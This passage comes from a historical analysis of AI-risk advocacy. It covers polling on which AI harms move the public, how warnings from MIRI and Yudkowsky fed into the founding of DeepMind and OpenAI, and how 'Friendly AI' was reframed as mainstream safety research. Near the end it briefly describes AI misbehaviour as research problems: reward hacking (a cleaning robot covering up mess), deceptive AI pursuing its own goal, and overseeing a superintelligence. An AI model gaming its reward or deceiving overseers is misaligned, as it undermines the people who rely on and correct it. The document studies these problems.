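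| Harm | Score on the index |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The leading harm scored exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers scaled the other harms against it. The score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is much better evidence than a stated preference, but that figure includes those who read about the environment. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Readers were also more likely to act if the harm was happening now, and if it fell on other people they felt responsible for.

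The post should be used with some caution. Its author misreports the third of Trippenbach's psychological barriers as the lack of a hero or a victim to root for. He also cites a Seismic Foundation survey as showing that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. But Trippenbach's team, two of whom worked at Seismic, cites the foundation's research as showing that this concern has held steady at around 60 per cent.

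The rankings from the trial and the American survey match at the bottom but differ near the top, partly because the American survey had no environmental theme. Other experiments fit the general pattern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a test in which 1,794 people read stories about harm from AI. Stories about a single victim, which extinction does not have, raised concern more than stories built on statistics did.

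Many people do believe the warning. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the same poll, 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Yet the largest protest held by the campaign group PauseAI, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison slightly favours the petition, because signing takes less effort than marching and a town can refuse a building permit, whereas nobody in London had the power to halt AI.

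### Why experts and donors are different

A campaign that wants a million signatures needs a message that works on average, but the Institute did not. Its argument won over Jaan Tallinn, a rich donor, and the Institute would still have benefited overall if 999 other people had been unmoved. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in AI safety, themselves included, and think this makes the group unusual.

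Legislators can be closer to donors than to voters in this respect. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, with persuading more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back safety measures publicly, and the group did so by talking about extinction. A politician who spends an hour on the subject can follow an argument that wouldn't fit on a poster. This helps MIRI's strategy, since policymakers were its main audience, although it also wanted voters to put pressure on them.

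The messenger also matters. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) tested the argument that Americans should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) used real petitions in an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found that politicising AI made people less ready to mobilise.

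Respondents in the Engagious research supported six policies, including an emergency "kill switch" for AI, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Campaigners may not need to mention extinction to win support for policies on this scale. Talking about jobs and children would bring in more people. In experiments on 10,800 Americans and Britons by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reading about existential risk did not reduce concern about present harms, which suggests that one subject need not distract from the other.

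MIRI's difficulty is that its remedy, a treaty that stops the largest companies in the world from building their next model, follows only from its own diagnosis. Someone who signs a petition because a data centre will raise the price of electricity can be satisfied with a cheaper tariff, and a parent worried about chatbots can be satisfied with an age limit. Neither has any reason to want the treaty. A movement that recruited them through those concerns would have to persuade them again, or settle for cheaper tariffs and age limits.

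## How warnings about AI helped to found DeepMind and OpenAI

Some of the people who took the warnings about AI most seriously decided to build it themselves. On 3 February 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said he had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

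If Altman was right, the Institute's outreach helped to start the race that MIRI now wants governments to stop, which is worse than diluting its message. But the evidence is much stronger for some of his claims than for others.

### How DeepMind's founders reached Thiel

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Legg had the closest links to the Institute. He had once worked for Ben Goertzel and later suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to him. In June 2008 he defended his doctoral thesis at USI, a Swiss university, which announced it in *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008). The thesis was about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that combines a universal prediction method with decision theory.

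The Institute's Canadian branch reportedly gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his thesis. The source is poor, since the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg* traces the claim to the introduction of an email interview on a self-published blog. Even if he received it, a prize for a finished thesis can't explain why he wrote it. But Legg certainly knew the Institute's ideas, since he commented on the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong and discussed the Institute's strategy on his own blog. In 2011 he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease.

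Hassabis, a neuroscientist who had been one of the world's best young chess players, was doing research at University College London in 2009. A lecture Legg gave there on dangerous AI drew Hassabis to him. The next year both men spoke at the Singularity Summit.

Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 people. Hassabis prepared for a year before meeting Thiel at a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco. Knowing that Thiel loved chess, he talked about the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same but have very different strengths. Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day, according to Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023).

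Thiel and his venture capital firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became DeepMind's first major backers. Thiel was already the Institute's largest donor. In a 2017 talk, Hassabis recalled that Thiel decided during their first pitch meeting to invest, although he had never put money into a company outside the United States and needed persuading that one could succeed in London.

Jaan Tallinn's fund stayed out of DeepMind's first funding round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Critics sometimes name Tallinn alongside Thiel as an original funder, an error Tallinn has corrected.

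The Institute's contacts helped Hassabis to meet Thiel, but Thiel was probably attracted by the prospect of AGI rather than by concern about its danger. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), reports that Thiel was comfortable investing partly because few others would. By late 2012 he no longer wanted to invest more, because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. He had also told the 2009 Summit that he was more worried about technology arriving too slowly.

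### From DeepMind to Musk and Google

The warning itself seems to have led Elon Musk to invest. He met Hassabis about two years later at a conference organized by Thiel's fund, and they had lunch at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said he wanted to colonize Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there, which Musk had not considered. Metz and colleagues report that Musk soon put money into DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

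According to Mallaby, Musk then boasted about his investment to Google co-founder Larry Page, which may have prompted Google to buy DeepMind. Google paid a reported $650 million in 2014. DeepMind's founders had insisted that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused those conditions.

Musk was unhappy about the sale, partly because he disagreed with Page about what AI was for. At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, Page said people would eventually merge with machines, and many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best won. When Musk objected that this would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI existed essentially because of a conversation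 like this.

### The founding of OpenAI

Musk and Altman had begun planning the laboratory before that party, so Musk's version is too simple. Both had warned publicly about AI. In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He also recommended Bostrom's book. The people he thanked for reading drafts of that post and its sequel included Luke Muehlhauser, who still ran MIRI; Holden Karnofsky; and Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic.

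Three months later, Altman proposed building the technology he had warned about. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages made public by Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and by the company's replies. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, referring to the American programme that built the first atomic bomb.

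A month later he had a fuller plan. The laboratory would create "the first general AI", treat safety as "a first-class requirement", and start with seven to ten people. A foundation would own the technology, and five governors would decide how to use it when that was unclear. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires as governors.

Altman also advised delaying a letter about regulating AI until the laboratory was under way, and Musk replied, "Agree on all." Both men still wanted rules, but they put building AI first. Altman wanted to present the letter as coming from someone who was now building AI, and he suspected that more people would support it once it was out.

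In November Altman planned bylaws under which the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. But in the opening paragraphs they drafted for the December announcement, he and Musk didn't mention danger. They promised to benefit humanity and to keep AI out of "the hands of the few". Musk said the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people. He also wanted to promise $1 billion instead of $100 million, so that the laboratory wouldn't look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide, but eventually gave less than $45 million.

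One reading of this is that Altman used Musk's fear to raise money. The reviewer Tim Wu got that impression from *The Optimist*, Hagey's 2025 biography written with Altman's cooperation, and wrote that Altman had turned "Musk's paranoia into enormous sums of money". Musk was certainly afraid of Google. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever recalled his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Altman's first email appealed to that concern, but he would probably have written the same thing if he shared it.

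Altman may also have wanted to build AGI before he started warning about it. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), he recalled that people were afraid to talk to him in 2014 "because I was saying I wanted to start an AGI effort". If he remembered the year correctly, he was talking about starting one before he wrote his blog post.

In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's founding mission (Michigan Public, 2026). The emails are better evidence of what the founders intended than the testimony, because the people who wrote them were not yet trying to win a lawsuit.

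### How good is the evidence?

| Claim | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The Institute's Canadian branch gave Legg a prize | An interview on a self-published blog | Weak |
| Legg's lecture brought Hassabis to him | Later accounts of how the founders met | Moderate |
| Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel | Newspaper interviews, Altman's post and Yudkowsky's own 2025 book | Strong |
| Thiel was DeepMind's first major investor | Reporters and Hassabis agree | Strong |
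| Fear of AI led Musk to invest in DeepMind | Later accounts of one lunch | Moderate |
| Fear of AI in Google's hands helped to produce OpenAI | Emails and public statements from the time | Strong |
| Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI | Altman's post, seven years later | Weak to moderate |

The introduction to Thiel is particularly well supported because Yudkowsky confirms it, although he has good reason to wish it had not happened. Altman's claim about OpenAI has weaker support. His emails to Musk in May and June 2015 mention Google, but not Yudkowsky or MIRI. Any influence they had on him probably came through Bostrom's book and people such as Muehlhauser. Altman was also teasing Yudkowsky, who thought OpenAI might kill everyone, so he may not have been trying to give a careful account.

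Still, Yudkowsky's ideas were common among the people who joined OpenAI. Hagey's book opens with a dinner in November 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman. At the dinner, Thiel warned Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company". Thiel was exaggerating, but he had known both men for years.

### Why a warning can attract builders

Anyone who says that AI could kill everybody is also saying that AI could become extremely powerful. An investor may take this as a forecast of an enormous market, and an ambitious engineer may see the most important problem in the world, with hardly anyone working on it. Yudkowsky could not easily have left AI's potential power out of his warnings, because any AI capable enough to be dangerous would also be capable enough to be useful.

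People who believe the warning need only one more premise, that somebody will build AI whatever happens, to argue that careful people should build it first. In an email of May 2015, Altman wondered whether anyone could stop AI and, within three sentences, suggested that someone should build it before Google did.

The Institute had spread a version of this argument itself, since it planned to build a safe AI before others built an unsafe one. The DeepMind founders therefore understood the Institute correctly when they decided that knowing the risks made them the right people to protect the world. They accepted its plan to build a safe AI first, but not its condition that the problem of an AI's goals be solved before building one. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction, since the aim was to reduce the dangers, not to pause the technology.

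A new group can always use the same argument against the last group that used it. Musk and Altman used it against Google, which by then owned DeepMind. Amodei objected that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was making the company too commercial, and he tried and failed to get the board to remove Altman. In 2021 he and about 15 others started Anthropic. Musk founded another AI company, xAI, in 2023. Each group believed it would handle AI more responsibly than the existing companies, and became another competitor to them.

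A moral purpose also helped with hiring, because researchers who believed in the mission would work for less. On the day OpenAI was announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits "massive counteroffers". He told Musk that the recruits weren't worried, because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side, but he raised their pay anyway. By February 2016 the founding team was earning $275,000 a year plus some Y Combinator stock, while Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year.

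The founders knew the main objection to giving away their research. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court documents wrote to Musk that doing so might make the world more dangerous. Sutskever, the chief scientist, fairly summarized the argument that if AI suddenly became much more capable, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help unscrupulous people with a lot of hardware. He replied that OpenAI could share less as it got closer to building AI, but that openness was "definitely the right strategy" for now, at least for recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup."

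OpenAI's founders had worried that one company would control AI, but seven years later its chief executive was looking for ways to keep newcomers out. In an October 2022 email to the board, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Altman proposed openly releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

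### Why co-optation fits badly

Selznick's definition of co-optation requires an established organization that absorbs outsiders to protect itself. When Yudkowsky made his introduction, DeepMind was a small new company that did not need protection from the Institute, and OpenAI did not exist. Gamson's grid also fits poorly, because it assumes that the challenger's opponent exists from the start, whereas these challengers helped to create the organizations they later opposed.

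The grid fits what happened afterwards better. AI companies hired safety researchers and consulted people who worried about extinction, which is a form of acceptance. Whether the cause gained anything depends on what the companies then did differently. The word "singularity" is a small example of language that stayed in use without the warning it used to carry. Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Fortune (2026) reported that he did not think this meant the end of the world.

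Google's purchase of DeepMind is closer to what Selznick described. It was formal co-optation, in which DeepMind's founders got an ethics board and Musk got a seat on it but no control over the company. The arrangement failed almost immediately. By the time the board first met, at SpaceX on 14 August 2015, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan for a rival, OpenAI, which they announced four months later. Reid Hoffman, another early backer of OpenAI, also attended the meeting. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed by guests who had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them.

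Yudkowsky also does not count as co-opted under the best test suggested earlier, which is whether a critic keeps criticizing when it hurts their interests. He has condemned OpenAI repeatedly, though friendlier relations would have been useful to MIRI. Thiel, his former donor, has also turned against him. In a private lecture in September 2025, Thiel said that the modern Antichrist would be someone who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to recordings described by Gizmodo.

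Frame alignment is a better description. People like Hassabis, Musk and Altman largely accepted Yudkowsky and Bostrom's diagnosis. But most of them already liked founding companies and believed they could solve hard problems that way, and they chose a remedy to match.

### What would have happened anyway

Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and Thiel invested in DeepMind, but neither act amounts to causing modern AI. Hassabis would probably have reached Thiel without the introduction, since he had spent a year preparing to meet him and was speaking at a conference Thiel supported. Thiel's money would have been harder to replace, because few investors took AGI seriously in 2010. Without it, DeepMind might have started later, with less money, or not at all.

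Other people were making the technical progress that attracted big companies. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two students, one of them Sutskever, trained a neural network that recognized objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million. The three researchers held an auction and stopped it when Google bid $44 million. DeepMind also took part but soon dropped out. None of this depended on the Institute. Google already had its own neural network researchers, so it would have spent heavily on AI even if DeepMind had never existed.

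DeepMind still made a difference. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, a feat most researchers had expected to take another ten years. The victory persuaded a lot of people that AI was moving faster than they had thought. It doesn't show that DeepMind brought general AI ten years closer, since Go is one game and other companies were working on it too.

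OpenAI probably changed the timetable of AI development more than DeepMind did. Google researchers invented the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, in 2017. According to the *Book review*, OpenAI was quicker to bet on making such models much larger, while DeepMind underestimated the value of size around 2019 and fell behind for a while. Someone else might have made that bet within a year or two, because the idea was published and the necessary computers were getting cheaper, but nobody can say how long it would have taken.

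Until ChatGPT, companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. Mallaby reports that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. "Once ChatGPT had been embraced by consumers, the incentives for gradualism crumbled," he writes. Hassabis told him five months later that it was "wartime".

The early warnings probably helped DeepMind to start when it did, and they gave OpenAI's founders a large part of their reason to start it, but they did not cause the AI boom. It is much less certain how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result, and a speedup of a few months would matter far less than one of several years.

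### Months lost against safety gained

A simple calculation with invented figures shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose 1,200 people would be working on AI safety in the period just before AI became dangerous. If the new companies made that moment arrive *m* months earlier, the field would lose 100*m* researcher-years of work. Suppose the companies also trained and paid for *G* researcher-years of safety work that nobody would otherwise have done. The net effect would be *G* − 100*m* researcher-years.

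| Speed-up | Net effect if the companies added 500 researcher-years | Net effect if they added 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | +200 | +1,200 |
| 12 months | −700 | +300 |
| 24 months | −1,900 | −900 |

The companies do as much good as harm if they bring dangerous AI forward by 5 months on the lower estimate, or by 15 months on the higher one. Someone who thinks OpenAI brought it forward by three months should therefore be glad that the company had safety-minded founders, while someone who thinks it was two years should not, even if they agree about everything else. Losing these months does a lot of harm because they are the last ones before dangerous AI arrives, when the field is largest and has the most advanced systems to study.

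The calculation also shows that whether Yudkowsky caused these companies to exist matters less than people think, because it affects how much blame or credit he deserves but not which of the two. If there was only a one in four chance that his influence made the difference, both the loss and the gain shrink to a quarter.

Real safety work is harder to separate from the speed-up. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, who wanted AI to do what people intended, published a method for training an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. One of them, Paul Christiano, had earlier attended MIRI's first workshop on mathematical logic. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT pleasant to talk to, which helped to sell it, so the same work would count as both a safety benefit and a contribution to the speed-up.

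Altman disputes that speed is a drawback. In the exchange where he praised Yudkowsky, he said the safest future was probably one in which powerful AI arrives soon but then improves slowly. Starting early could help if it gives people more time to learn from weaker systems. But this argument is a weaker defence of OpenAI if the company also made AI improve faster, and ChatGPT seems to have encouraged AI developers to speed up.

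### The argument over the founders

Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else Musk had done could make up for it. He believed that AI researchers had begun to cooperate and that Musk turned the field into a contest over who would get the technology. He also thought OpenAI had made it look selfish to argue against spreading dangerous AI as widely as possible.

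Mallaby's history partly supports him. Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", but he thought a single project would be the safest way to build superintelligence, and he imagined gathering the best scientists in a secluded place to work on it. OpenAI's founding ended whatever chance that plan had. The chance may have been small anyway, since Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already bidding for researchers and had no obvious reason to leave the work to a Google-owned company. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, though his reviewer on LessWrong is not convinced.

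Funders of safety research have also taken the charge seriously. In a 2021 interview, Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, repeated the writer Michael Nielsen's suggestion that worries about extinction had helped to create DeepMind and OpenAI and so accelerated AI. Berger did not say Nielsen was right, but he thought the effective altruism community had not really grappled with the possibility. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

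Anthropic's founders face a similar accusation. In 2025 a critic on LessWrong called them "moderate accelerationists", arguing that they believed in caution but kept finding reasons to build the next model. Amodei led the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and several of his future co-founders helped to show that language models improve predictably as they get larger. This work gave other companies a reason to spend money on larger models. The founders then left to start a competitor, which took $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

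Their defenders reply that AI companies would have existed anyway, all of them run by people like Page. DeepMind's founders accepted less money from Google because Google agreed to conditions that Facebook refused. Safety-minded founders also hired researchers who could test their companies' best models, which nobody at MIRI could have done from outside. Politicians listened to the 2023 statement on extinction partly because people who were building AI had signed it.

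The defence is stronger for the warnings than for the companies. If Yudkowsky and Bostrom had said nothing, Google and Baidu would still have bid for Hinton, and fewer people would have thought about the danger. But Yudkowsky could have published everything he wrote without introducing an AGI company to a rich investor, and Musk and Altman could have spent their money and influence on the regulation letter instead.

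Evidence that careful founders improve their own companies also doesn't show that they make the whole industry more careful. Anthropic had built a chatbot before ChatGPT came out, but it showed restraint by not releasing it and gave up a chance to be first. But OpenAI released ChatGPT because it heard that Anthropic was about to release its chatbot.

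## From Friendly AI to AI safety: entry into universities, companies and governments

DeepMind's founders and Elon Musk took the danger of AI seriously, but in 2014 most academic AI researchers did not. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalls in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". The name "Friendly AI" probably made them less receptive. Between 2015 and 2017, people who shared the Institute's worry found terms that mainstream researchers could use without embarrassment.

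### Wording that engineers could sign

On 2 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, less than a year old, opened a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". It was run very differently from the Singularity Summit. The organizers invited no journalists and, as the LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI* noted, announced the conference only after it was over. Participants needed permission to repeat what a speaker had said. Jaan Tallinn helped pay for the conference, and the programme committee included Stuart Russell, all three founders of DeepMind and Google's director of research.

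The programme, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), lists 17 talks. Four of them (24 per cent) belonged to a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. The term "Friendly AI" appears only in that session, in a question about whether it is possible. The other talks covered jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI. By the strict count given earlier, only one talk in 14 at the last Summit dealt with AI risk. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since a talk about an intelligence explosion need not be a warning, but AI risk did not get a smaller share of the programme in Puerto Rico. The audience there also included people who ran AI laboratories.

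The open letter that followed had over 70 signatures by 11 January 2015, when the Cambridge risk centre CSER published its notice, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. In the text given in Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the signatories recommended research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The text mentions "potential pitfalls" but does not use the words "risk", "danger", "safety", "superintelligence" or "extinction".

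Yudkowsky signed it, as did Ben Goertzel, who had rejected the Institute's "Scary Idea" in 2010; Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory; and Neil Jacobstein of Singularity University. They could all sign despite such wide disagreements because almost all engineers want a system to do what its makers want. For the same reason, a signature is weak evidence that the signer had accepted the Institute's argument.

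The accompanying research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), was more specific. It began with short-term questions, such as who is liable when a self-driving car crashes and whether autonomous weapons can obey the laws of war. It then discussed proofs that a software system will meet certain requirements if its environment meets certain assumptions. The system can still do harm if the assumptions are false or the requirements are badly chosen. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible will empty its container on the floor and collect the same dirt again. Karnofsky had warned the Institute about both kinds of failure in 2012, but a researcher could now work on them without having an opinion about superintelligence.

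Russell and colleagues discussed long-term risk last and made a deliberately modest argument for studying it. They compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. Unlike Bostrom's case, this argument requires only that the risk not be negligible. That makes it much harder to reject, but it also justifies much less, since it supports modest spending on research rather than halting AI development.

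### Where Musk's money went

Musk attended the conference and within days promised $10 million for research. He explained that leading AI researchers were saying "that AI safety is important", a phrase the letter did not use. According to CSER (2015), most of the money was for technical research and the rest for fields such as economics, law and policy.

The Future of Life Institute called for proposals and planned to award about $6 million in the first round. Nearly 300 teams applied. Musk had required the institute to spend $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project used up part of the first year's allowance and left the same amount unspent in each later year, so the panel could not spend all the money if it funded any short projects. Open Philanthropy persuaded many applicants to spread their projects over more years and added $1,186,000, which allowed the panel to fund every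 proposal it had judged strongest.

In July 2015 the organizers announced 37 awards worth about $7 million and kept Musk's remaining $4 million for later. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, describes several. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI would study how to keep superintelligent systems "aligned with human values". Other grants funded projects on AI's economic effects, human control of weapons and how to explain a robot's decisions. The future-risk institutes at Oxford and Cambridge received £1 million between them, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

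The grants were a gain for the cause. Open Philanthropy called them the first set explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety, and most of the winners could not have expected much from the usual public funders. But the organizers told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might be partly why deep learning, the method behind almost all of today's AI, was under-represented among the winners. It also thought it fairly likely that some projects would have found money elsewhere.

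The announcement quoted Tallinn, who compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket. He said the first challenge is to "maximize acceleration", and steering matters once the rocket picks up speed. This reverses the order the Institute had believed in since about 2003, which was that the steering had to come first. Tallinn was one of its most committed donors, though, and he may just have been choosing a comparison that engineers would like.

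### From extinction to accidents

Dario Amodei helped review those applications for Open Philanthropy. A year later, while at Google, he was first author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), the paper that did most to make safety an ordinary topic in machine learning. His co-authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about "accidents", defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from poor design. It divides the subject into five problems and uses a cleaning robot as its running example.

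- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** It earns its reward for seeing no mess by covering the mess up.
- **Scalable supervision.** Its owner can't check every decision, so it has to learn from occasional advice which objects are rubbish.
- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with mopping methods, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
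- **Distributional shift.** Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

None of these problems requires a machine cleverer than a person, but *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) connects them to older fears: side effects to Bostrom's paperclip-making AI, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's deceptive AI, and supervision to the problem of overseeing a superintelligence.

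| Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|
| A "Friendly, self-improving" AI (the Institute, from 2000) | "Robust and beneficial" AI (open letter, 2015) |
| An AI turns the Earth into paperclips (Bostrom) | "Avoiding side effects" (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) |
| An AI deceives people to reach its own goal (Yudkowsky) | "Avoiding reward hacking" (Amodei and colleagues) |
| Controlling a superintelligence (Bostrom) | "Scalable supervision" (Amodei and colleagues) |
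| Human extinction | "Potential pitfalls" (open letter); "accidents" (Amodei and colleagues) |

In Snow and colleagues' terms, the letter was mainly frame amplification, because it emphasized something engineers already valued, software that works. The agenda's sections on jobs and privacy were frame extension. *Concrete Problems* was frame bridging, because it persuaded two groups who had hardly spoken to each other that they were worried about versions of the same fault.

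The new wording kept, on a smaller scale, the diagnosis that a machine does what its designers specified instead of what they wanted. The important change was to the remedy. The Institute had wanted safety to come first, but researchers could now work on it while their employers built more capable systems, and most of those who wrote *Concrete Problems* were soon doing so. As late as 2020, safety researchers complained that no technical research agenda openly discussed extinction at any length.

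MIRI moved in the same direction for a while. In a 2016 talk, published with the article *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor started from the idea that future general AI might have a lot in common with current machine learning. MIRI called the resulting agenda "Alignment for Advanced ML Systems".

Stronger language returned in January 2017, which is evidence against a steady dilution of the message. The Future of Life Institute held its second conference that month at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on limits for genetic engineering. Participants drew up 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90 per cent of them supported. These included planning against "catastrophic or existential risks" and strict controls on AI that improves itself. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI endorsed the principles.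 Two years of tactful wording had won laboratory leaders' support for the Institute's central concerns. But the principles were not binding. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, yet OpenAI later rushed to release ChatGPT before a competitor could release its own product.

### What "safety" and "alignment" came to mean

When CSER announced the open letter in 2015, it listed "AI scientists" separately from "AI safety researchers", which then meant people who worried about superintelligence. Its examples of AI safety researchers were Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, none of whom built AI.

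The word "safety" also had an older meaning in engineering. Safety engineers identify how a bridge or an aircraft might fail, estimate how likely each failure is, and reduce the total risk. As early as 2013, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, who also wrote *The Singularity Wars*, proposed treating advanced AI this way. The idea was sensible, but it made "AI safety" a phrase that could also describe preventing failures in any AI product.

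By 2021 the two meanings had merged. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a paper by machine learning researchers, still emphasized long-term and extreme risks, but it also presented safety as a way to help essential technologies "operate reliably". Its example of a system that fails under unusual conditions was the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading programs overreacted to one another and wiped about a trillion dollars off share values within minutes. Readers could understand this problem without imagining a superintelligence. In this broader sense, a company that makes its chatbot crash less often or insult fewer customers can correctly describe the work as safety.

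The meaning of "alignment" also broadened. In MIRI's 2015 grant, it referred to superintelligent systems. After ChatGPT, companies used it for training a model to be helpful and polite, and Roytburg and Miller use it for research on social bias as well. People who still meant the original problem needed narrower terms, so some say "AGI safety", and Yudkowsky has half-jokingly used "AI notkilleveryoneism".

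The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish three definitions of the field.

| Definition | What counts as AI safety | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | Any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI | Questions that aren't about harm, such as who has a right to hold power |
| Catastrophic Conception | Research on catastrophes that future systems might cause | Bias, privacy, misinformation and most present harms |
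| Engineering Conception | Research that uses the methods of safety engineering | Philosophical arguments such as Bostrom's, and many policy proposals |

They found that many researchers accept the first definition when asked but behave as if the second were true. They argue for the first because it explains what the field's different research programmes have in common, and because adopting it would probably reduce harm, since the definition of a field affects who gets funding and which experts politicians consult. On their view, governments should include researchers who study bias in discussions of AI safety.

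The third definition is hard to accept because it would exclude *Superintelligence*, which did more than almost any other book to create the field. The first is a fair guide to whom to invite, but it is much less useful for judging whether the original aim was diluted. A company could double its spending on "safety" in this sense while spending less on preventing a catastrophe. Anyone checking for that would need the budget broken down by type of harm.

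### Two groups that seldom write together

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers who study catastrophic harms to work more closely with those who study social harms. Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the two groups are. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and had a language model check the matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 45 per cent were purely about safety, 46 per cent purely about ethics, and 9 per cent about both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

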